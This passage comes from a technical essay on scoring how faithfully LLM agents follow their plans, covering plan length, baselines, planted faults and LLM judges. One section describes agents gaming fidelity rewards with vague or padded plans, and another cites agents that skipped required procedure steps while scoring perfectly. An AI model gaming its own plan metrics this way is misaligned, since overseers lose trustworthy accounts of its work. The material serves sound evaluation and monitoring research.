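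The same arithmetic also casts doubt on Oota and colleagues' conclusion that hierarchical plans are particularly difficult for a ReAct loop to preserve. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 passed 29.0% of the time with fixed plans and 14.5% with hierarchical ones. But its fixed plans averaged 4.7 steps and its hierarchical plans 9.8, which implies per-step pass rates of 0.77 for fixed plans and 0.82 for hierarchical ones. For Qwen3.6, the rates are 0.72 and 0.77. Agents may therefore have been at least as reliable per step with hierarchical plans as with fixed ones, although using an average length somewhat overstates the per-step rate for whichever type varies more in length.

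On ALFWorld, by contrast, hierarchical plans still do worse after this adjustment, so length can't explain all of the difference. The implied rate for Qwen3.6 is 0.71 with hierarchical plans and 0.79 with sequential ones. The gap is larger for Gemma-4, whose rates are 0.62 and 0.85.

### Completing more steps but scoring lower

For enforced plans, Oota and colleagues report "adherence", the share of planned units completed. Plan length may affect this score too. The table compares fixed plans with hierarchical ones, counting only the lowest level of each hierarchy. The SWE-bench Verified completion figures come from a single seed.

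| Benchmark | Model | Fixed: completed of planned | Fixed: adherence | Hierarchical: completed of planned | Hierarchical: adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.17 of 5.92 | 0.871 | 10.44 of 13.06 | 0.812 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 5.05 of 5.87 | 0.864 | 8.18 of 10.48 | 0.793 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 5.80 of 6.24 | 0.930 | 11.01 of 13.18 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 1.41 of 4.79 | 0.297 | 2.04 of 13.65 | 0.163 |
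| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 1.70 of 5.49 | 0.311 | 2.39 of 9.37 | 0.271 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 2.59 of 4.60 | 0.558 | 2.64 of 4.80 | 0.542 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 2.60 of 4.99 | 0.521 | 2.65 of 5.23 | 0.504 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 1.22 of 3.81 | 0.334 | 1.95 of 7.40 | 0.311 |

On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 completed more units with hierarchical plans than with fixed ones, but its adherence score was little more than half as high. On ALFWorld, where the figures come from three seeds, all three models also completed more units with hierarchical plans but had lower adherence scores. A reader who saw only the adherence scores would think the agents had done less with hierarchical plans.

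The number of completed units doesn't show which agent did more work, because two narrow steps may be less work than one broad step. Success rates are more useful. On ALFWorld, hierarchical execution solved more tasks than fixed plans for all three models. With DeepSeek-V4, it solved 84.0% of tasks, compared with 55.6% for fixed plans. It also fixed more bugs on SWE-bench Verified. Its lower adherence evidently doesn't reflect less useful work on those benchmarks.

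Mind2Web comes close to a control for plan length, because DeepSeek-V4's fixed and hierarchical plans there were almost the same length. Its adherence was also almost the same, so most of the large gap on SWE-bench Verified may come from the number of planned units rather than the hierarchical structure. But Gemma-4's hierarchical plans on Mind2Web were nearly twice as long as its fixed plans, and its adherence fell only from 0.334 to 0.311, so longer plans don't always lower adherence much.

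Length may also have mattered among the hierarchical plans themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 2.04 of 13.65 units, a ratio of 0.149, but the published figure is 0.163. The published figure probably averages each task's completed share, which counts every task equally, whereas dividing the two averages gives more weight to tasks with longer plans. If so, the lower ratio means that agents completed smaller shares of the longer plans. The same is true of all three models' hierarchical plans on ALFWorld.

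### Experiments on plan detail and planning horizon

Measuring the effect of granularity properly would require several versions of each plan with different amounts of detail. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, created such versions to train a planner. For each training task in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a text game of science experiments), they had GPT-4o write five plans, each at three levels of detail. Every level was a complete plan for the task, and each level after the first added conditions or details to the previous one.

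The researchers gave an agent the first level of each plan, the first two levels or all three, which made 15 versions per task. They ran every version several times and kept the one with the highest average reward, choosing the version with the fewest levels if there was a tie. The planner trained on these choices, AdaPlan-H, learned how much detail to write for a given task.

In 18 of 20 comparisons, agents scored higher with AdaPlan-H than with an earlier planner that always wrote plans at a single level of detail. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, for example, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 88.8% of the time with AdaPlan-H and 82.8% with the earlier planner. The right amount of detail may account for some of this improvement, but so may differences in how the two planners were trained.

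Tan and colleagues scored rewards rather than fidelity, but their design would suit a fidelity experiment. An evaluator could compare one trace with its plan at all three levels of detail. Any difference in score would come from the measurement, because the agent's actions would be identical. Comparing runs that received different levels would not isolate this effect, since the extra detail might also change what the agent did.

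Extra detail in a plan can change an agent's behaviour. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* found that low-level plans could limit web agents' exploration on some easy tasks. Its planner prompt specifies high-level subtasks and discourages overly detailed actions, leaving the executor to work out the clicks. This is sensible for completing tasks, but it would probably also raise a coverage score. A developer who changed the prompt to request more detail might see fidelity fall and wrongly blame the executor.

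In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) varied how far ahead an agent plans (the planning horizon) rather than how detailed its plan is. In one condition, the model wrote out all the tool calls it expected to need and planned again only if a call failed. In the other, it chose one call at a time. The agents had to answer questions using structured databases or Wikipedia articles.

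Planning the whole task in advance was about as accurate as planning one call at a time in most settings, and it typically used a third to half as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, one of the database benchmarks, accuracy was 80.4% with full plans and 80.6% with single steps, but full plans used 43,719 input tokens per question, compared with 119,431 for single steps.

These plans were about as narrow as a plan can be, because each step was a tool call with its arguments. Their success suggests that committing to details in advance is less of a problem when tools and data are stable and the question is well defined. Otani and colleagues accept that planning one step at a time may still be better for exploratory tasks. We can't learn much about fidelity from these results, however, because a program ran the planned calls directly. The trace would match the plan until a call failed,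 regardless of how inclined the model was to follow it.

They also found that questions requiring a longer chain of dependent calls were harder under both methods. With full plans on KQA Pro, a one-standard-deviation increase in chain length roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's odds of a correct answer. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent penalty for long plans comes from the difficulty of the tasks. A fair test would compare broad and narrow plans for the same task.

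### The incentive to write vague plans

An agent rewarded for following its plans can raise its score by following them more closely or by promising less, which is much easier. For example, the refund agent gets a perfect coverage score without changing its behaviour if its plan is just "look into the charge" and "resolve it and tell the customer". Training that rewards an agent for covering its own plans could therefore favour vague plans, even if nobody intended that. Elkoussy and Perez avoided this problem when they trained a model to follow procedures, because the procedures came from the prompt and the model couldn't reword them.

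A vague plan can still be honest. The agent did look into the charge and resolve the complaint in its own way, so 1.00 is the correct score under this metric. But the manager who approved the plan learned almost nothing from it. They had no reason to expect store credit and no basis for saying afterward that the agent hadn't followed the plan.

A separate score for plan quality could provide some protection against vague plans. The rubric that Oota and colleagues used covers whether steps are clear and actionable, and lists "insufficient detail" among the minor problems that reduce a plan from 3 to 2. The judge receives the goal, the tools and the plan but nothing about the execution, so a good outcome can't raise a vague plan's quality score. But losing one point may not discourage vagueness if it also raises the fidelity score from 1 to 3.

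Rewarding detail directly would create the opposite incentive, to pad plans with trivial steps. Suppose the refund agent added five easy steps, such as opening the ticket and reading the order status, and made a tool call for each. Its coverage would rise from 0.60 (3/5) to 0.80 (8/10), although it still didn't ask for confirmation or issue the refund. Counting steps doesn't show whether the added detail is useful to the person reading the plan, so an evaluator would have to judge that.

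### Making scores more comparable

Giving every agent the same plan avoids many of these problems. Liu and colleagues did this with SWE-agent's four-phase plan, so differences in how models write plans can't affect their compliance scores. Their measure of order considers only the first time each phase occurs, so later returns to a phase make no difference. In one example, reproduction first occurs at position 1, navigation at 5, patching at 8 and validation at 10. Navigation should come before reproduction, so at most three of the four phases are in the right order relative to one another. However, a phase can contain dozens of calls, and an agent that spent most of them editing the wrong file would still have reached the patching phase. This approach also doesn't help with declared plans, which agents write for themselves.

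An evaluator could instead rewrite declared plans to a common level of detail before scoring them. Aghzal and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the human plans in their study, rewording steps that were too specific, such as one that went directly to a link. Removing detail is fairly safe, because an agent that planned to refund a duplicate charge also planned to resolve the complaint. Adding detail is much riskier, because a rewriter who turned "resolve it" into "refund the duplicate charge" would hold the agent to a step it never declared.

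The plans therefore all have to be rewritten to match the least detailed one. Reducing the five-step refund plan to two steps would make it comparable with the vague plan, but it would also remove the request for confirmation, so the evaluator could no longer tell that the agent skipped this safeguard. Rewriting seems most useful when all the plans are already fairly detailed.

Nested plans can keep both levels of detail. Process mining already has such models, and *Discovering Hierarchical Process Models* (2023) describes an abstract model with a refined model beneath it. Suppose the refund agent had declared its two broad steps with P1 and P2 under the first and P3 to P5 under the second. If a broad step counts as complete only when every step under it is complete, coverage is 1/2 at the top and 3/5 at the bottom. Together, these scores show that the agent finished its investigation and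 that all the deviations came in the second part. If one completed step were enough, the top score would be 2/2, so the evaluator has to state the rule. The stricter rule also gives the broad steps a definite meaning, which makes it harder to count whatever the agent happened to do as part of "resolve it".

When plans have only one level, comparing plans of similar length is a simple improvement. Like separating plans by type, this can change which model looks best. Gemma-4 had the lowest published overall pass rate on ALFWorld, 21.5%, but the highest pass rate for plans of four or five steps.

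Length is an imperfect measure of detail. A six-step plan is very detailed for an ALFWorld task that an expert finishes in four actions, but it leaves out several actions if the task takes nine. A better measure would be the number of planned steps divided by the number of actions in a reference solution, and evaluators could then compare plans with similar ratios. ALFWorld's expert demonstrations could serve as reference solutions. The required calls that Otani and colleagues derived from the datasets' own solutions would work equally well. For most real tasks nobody has written a reference solution, so the evaluator would need to estimate one.

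All-or-nothing scores fall as plans get longer, and per-step rates correct for this. An evaluator with access to the runs should count the matched steps directly, because estimating the per-step rate from a root of the pass rate requires the doubtful assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. But per-step rates don't correct for vagueness. Coverage is a per-step rate, and the two-step refund plan still got a perfect score on it.

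An evaluator can account for vagueness by reporting how many different traces a plan would accept. Suppose that looking up orders, fetching charges or exporting the record would each satisfy "look into the charge", and that a refund, store credit or closing the ticket would each count as resolving it. If the email comes last, the two-step plan accepts 3 × 3 = 9 traces of three calls. If each step of the five-step plan accepts only one tool, that plan accepts one trace of five calls. A coverage of 1.00 is less impressive when many different traces would have earned it. Process mining has a related measure called precision, which is low when a model permits a lot of behaviour that never appears in the log.

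Nobody can list every acceptable trace for an agent that can run arbitrary shell commands. It is more practical to show the judge each plan step before it sees the trace and ask which of the agent's tools could carry out that step. If the judge names most of the tools for most of the steps, high coverage is weak evidence that the agent followed its plan. If the judge later matches a step to a tool it hadn't named, such as export_customer_record for "look into the charge", it would have to explain why.

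## Checking that a fidelity score measures plan following

An agent can score well on plan-to-action fidelity without using its plan. Sometimes the task allows few other sequences of actions. If get_charges requires an order number that only get_orders supplies, a refund agent can't carry out P2 without first carrying out P1. An agent may also have learned a routine in training that happens to match the plan. For example, Liu and colleagues found that SWE-agent still followed much of the standard plan after they deleted it from the prompt.

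Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from the plan. A manager who approved P1 to P5 was correctly informed if the agent did those five things, even out of habit. But if the manager adds a step, such as calling customers who are owed more than $500, the agent won't make those calls out of habit. The manager needs to know whether the plan affects what the agent does, which a high score alone doesn't show.

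### Baselines for habit and chance

An agent could get a high fidelity score without following its plan, because habit or the limits of the task could lead it to the same steps. A no-plan baseline estimates how much of the score the agent would get without a plan. The evaluator runs the agent on the same tasks without a plan, then scores those traces against the plans from the ordinary runs.

A swapped-plan baseline scores an ordinary trace against a plan from another run. If both runs were of the same task, a high score means the agent's plans for that task are largely interchangeable. If the tasks were different, a high score suggests the plans are vague enough to match almost anything. The swapped plan should have about as many steps as the original, because length alone can change the score.

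Here are some invented coverage scores for two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, own plan | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Run without a plan, scored against the same plan | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary run, plan from another run of the task | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Gain over the no-plan baseline | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Agent A has the higher score, but having a plan changes its behaviour very little. Agent B completes less of its plan, but nearly half of its score depends on having one. Since A has less room to improve, the evaluator can also divide each agent's gain from having a plan by the largest gain possible, as kappa does for agreement. This gives 0.06/0.26 = 0.23 for A and 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 for B, so B still ranks higher.

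A shuffled trace may be too weak a baseline for order scores. Five steps have 120 possible orders, but the tools may permit only a few of them, so almost any working agent would beat a random shuffle. Oota and colleagues report no baseline for their order scores. They could get one by scoring each trace against the plan that the same model wrote for the same task with another seed.

A small gain doesn't prove that the agent ignored its plan, because the plan may describe what the agent would have done anyway. To tell these two cases apart, the evaluator needs a plan that differs from what the agent usually does. Liu and colleagues tried such a plan, telling SWE-agent to patch the bug before writing a test to reproduce it. Devstral-small still often wrote the test first. Its average order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, compared with 0.99 when they repeated the standard plan every five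 steps.

A score of 0.75 doesn't show substantial compliance. An agent that ignored the change completely would get that score, because three of the four phases would still be in the right relative order. An agent that followed the plan might also score 0.75. The scoring rules count a new test written after the patch as validation, so unless Liu and colleagues adjusted them for this plan, that agent would appear to have skipped reproduction.

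### Planting known deviations

Baselines show how much of a score depends on the plan, but not whether the method detects the deviations it is meant to count. To test that, an evaluator can take a trace that follows its plan, make one known change, and check whether the method detects it.

Suppose a refund agent carries out P1 to P5 properly, using one email to ask the customer to confirm and another to say that the refund is on its way. The evaluator could make these changes:

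| Change | Example | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the email asking for confirmation | P3 skipped |
| Insert | Add export_customer_record | One unannounced call |
| Replace | Use issue_store_credit instead of issue_refund | P4 substituted |
| Reorder | Issue the refund before asking the customer | P3 and P4 out of order |

The evaluator should count how often the method finds each kind of change, since a single average could hide that it misses every insertion. The unchanged traces show how often the method raises false alarms. Harmless changes, such as a retry after a timeout, are also useful to include because a good method should not flag them.

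Careless edits to a trace can leave contradictions that a judge can spot without comparing the trace with the plan. For example, the evaluator might delete the refund call but leave a later result showing that the money has gone out. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the edited calls in a fresh environment, so that every result is genuine, or by editing the plan instead of the trace. Removing P3 from the plan turns the request for confirmation into an unannounced call, and adding a step that the agent never took creates a skipped step.

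### Judges that see only the reply

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a test of this kind on a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure for refunds: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by introducing a single fault into a correct run and replaying the calls.

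Two judges used the same model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other received every step, with instructions to check each against the procedure. The table shows how often each judge flagged a run as faulty, and the closest equivalent in a comparison of plan and trace.

| Planted fault | Closest plan deviation | Reply only | Every step |
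|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Skipped step and an extra call | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Planned call with a wrong argument | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Skipped step | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | Planned call with a wrong argument | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | Steps never reached | 100% | 96% |
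| Adds an invented promise to the reply | None | 50% | 18% |
| No fault | None | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults leave the reply exactly as it was in the correct run, so the reply-only judge received identical text for both versions and flagged both equally often. It seems to catch a fair share of these faults only because it tends to flag certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run is correct. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, and some faults occurred only in runs where a refund was due.

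Mohammadi therefore recommends calculating "paired discrimination", the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of matching clean runs it flags. The reply-only judge scores zero on the first four faults, +0.66 on early stops and +0.16 on invented promises. The judge that saw every step scores +1.00 on each of the first four faults.

An evaluator who wants to detect skipped steps evidently has to show the judge the trace. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database and the agent's final message. Of these runs, 48 (83%) violated the required procedure at least once. Some violations were probably minor, though. One type, sending text to the user in the same message as a tool call, occurred in 128 of the 140 Claude runs.

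The judge's instructions also affect which faults it reports. In another test, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. The judge still flagged all 100 refunds made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. A judge asked whether the agent handled a case well may miss departures from the plan that it would report if asked about each step.

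A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If only 5% of real runs were faulty, that rate would make nearly half of the judge's flags wrong. A test of a monitoring system therefore needs many more clean runs than faulty ones.

Evaluators should also vary the invented promises they plant, because a judge may catch some far more often than others. Mohammadi used four. The judge that saw every step flagged the promise of an apology voucher in all 8 runs that included it, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined. Its overall flag rate of 18% therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher promise was used.

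### Faults in a procedure and departures from a plan

A written procedure is much like an instructed plan, and refunding without checking eligibility skips a step in both. But none of the faults in Mohammadi's study adds an unplanned step to an otherwise complete run, as the export does in the refund example, and none changes only the order of steps. The results therefore don't show whether the judge would detect either kind of deviation.

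Declared plans are probably harder to check than the procedure the judge used, which was clear, the same for all 400 runs, and included rules about arguments and amounts. With declared plans, the judge would have to find a new plan in each run, work out what vague steps allowed and notice revisions. A departure from a plan may also be sensible, while every planted fault was an error under the procedure.

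The clean runs were also unusually uniform because they all came from one script. Mohammadi wrote a simple rule that required calls to follow the script's order, and it caught every repeated lookup with no false alarms on the clean runs. He then ran Qwen2.5 as the support agent in 60 cases. The rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that his main rule checker had passed, often because the agent had escalated a case more than once. A strict order check can therefore perform perfectly on planted faults and still flag much of what a real agent does.

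The model judge also did worse on the real agent's runs. The rule checker found 13 faulty runs, all early stops, and the judge flagged only 6 of them, though it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. In the 7 real runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. The planted early stops instead ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the case.

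Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, planted errors on a much larger scale, in systems where several agents work together. They took tasks the systems could solve and had a language model alter an agent's prompt or replace its response to produce one or more of 14 types of error. These types, which included withholding information from other agents and skipping checks, came from an earlier analysis of over 150 real failures. This produced 9,533 labelled runs from six systems.

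Kong and colleagues kept only runs in which the planted errors made the task fail. This filter makes sense for training a model to explain failures, but it removes many deviations that matter for fidelity, such as when an agent skips a planned request for confirmation before issuing a refund that turns out to be correct. A similar filter would have removed 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faults.

The table shows how well models could name the faulty agent, the type of error, or both. It gives F1 scores in percent, where 100 is perfect, for errors planted for the test and for Who&When, a collection of 184 errors that people annotated.

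| | Planted: agent | Planted: type | Planted: both | Who&When: agent | Who&When: type | Who&When: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.5 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 49.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on planted errors | 76.5 | 27.5 | 16.6 | 51.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 7.9 | 53.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

Training more than doubled Qwen's score for finding the faulty agent among planted errors, but barely changed it on Who&When. Its score for naming the type of error on Who&When rose to 9.9, hardly above random guessing. Longer training kept improving results on planted errors but worsened them on Who&When. Kong and colleagues concluded that the model was learning the style of their synthetic data.

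The low scores for error type on Who&When may be partly due to the labels, because annotators explained each error in free text and another model sorted those explanations into the 14 types. The tested models are also old. Still, evaluators should check any method tuned on planted deviations against real deviations that people have marked.

### Human raters, repeated runs and other judges

People can disagree about whether a run followed its plan, and Oota and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of just 0.35. But when Liu and colleagues had two people assign 320 actions to the phases of SWE-agent's plan and compared their labels with automatic ones, a measure of agreement among all three came to 0.99. It is evidently much easier to identify what an action was doing than to judge whether a whole run kept to its plan.

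Raters should label each step and call separately, and the evaluator should report agreement for each type of deviation: skipped, unannounced, substituted and misplaced steps. Having at least three raters makes it easier to tell a careless rater from an unclear rule. The sample should include extra examples of rare deviations, because a random sample might contain hardly any substitutions.

The judge needs the same breakdown. The Qwen judge that saw every step detected 257 of Mohammadi's 300 faults but gave 74 of them the wrong type. It labeled only 14 of the 50 early stops correctly, mistaking 17 for unsupported claims and 11 for skipped preconditions. Such a judge could be good at finding runs to review but still give misleading counts of each type of deviation.

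Jia and colleagues judged each trace several times to measure consistency. Mohammadi instead took a majority vote of three judgements, which tripled the cost with no measurable gain. In 32 of the 42 runs where the vote missed an invented promise, all three judgements missed it.

A judge's verdicts can also change when its prompt stays the same. When Mohammadi repeated the August tests in October with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict on 289 of the 400 runs, while the judge that checked every step did so on 392. Evaluators who compare agents over several months should keep a fixed set of traces and judge it again whenever the model or software changes.

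Repeated runs of the agent measure a different kind of variation. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent three times on 497 bugs with the standard plan. Depending on the model, between 287 and 401 of the bugs had the same outcome in all three runs. In Oota and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4's pass rate for order had a standard deviation across seeds of 5.1 percentage points on ALFWorld's 134 tasks, but only 0.9 on Mind2Web's 1,341. A three-point gap between two agents on ALFWorld would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

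Finally, an evaluator can use a second judge model to check whether a result depends on the first. Mohammadi also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 score was still 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. If two judges disagree about which agent follows its plans more closely, the evaluator should have people read the traces that caused the disagreement before publishing a ranking.

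### What to publish with a score

A fidelity score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how they calculated it. Each choice below can change the score even when the agent's actions stay the same. The examples come from the refund run, except for the last, which uses the agent that wrote plans for 20 of its 100 tasks.

| What to state | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|
| Plan version: the first plan or the plan in force, and who approved any revisions | Coverage of 0.60 or 1.00 |
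| Segmentation: how the evaluator divided the plan and trace, and which steps were unscorable | Fitness of 0.50 with separate calls, or 0.55 with a2 and a3 grouped |
| Match rule: what counts as carrying out a step, and how much credit a substitution earns | Coverage of 0.60 with no credit for store credit, or 0.80 with full credit |
| Extra actions: whether they lower the score, and how retries count | Fitness of 0.50 if extra calls count, or 0.60 if they do not |
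| Plan length: the average and range, with scores for plans of similar length | Coverage of 1.00 for two broad steps, or 0.50 for ten narrow ones |
| Missing plans: how many runs had none, and what score they received | Average of 0.12, 0.60 or 0.92 |

The evaluator should also publish the baselines, the detection and false-alarm rates for planted deviations, and the judge's model, prompt and software version. A summary for one agent, with invented numbers, might read: "Coverage was 0.80 against the first plan, and 0.74 for runs without a plan. Of 100 runs, 92 had a plan, with a median of five scorable steps, and we excluded the other eight. Substitutions earned no credit, and extra calls did not affect coverage. The judge detected 90% of planted skipped steps but only 55% of planted extra calls." A manager could see from this summary that the judge can't be relied on to catch an unannounced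 export.
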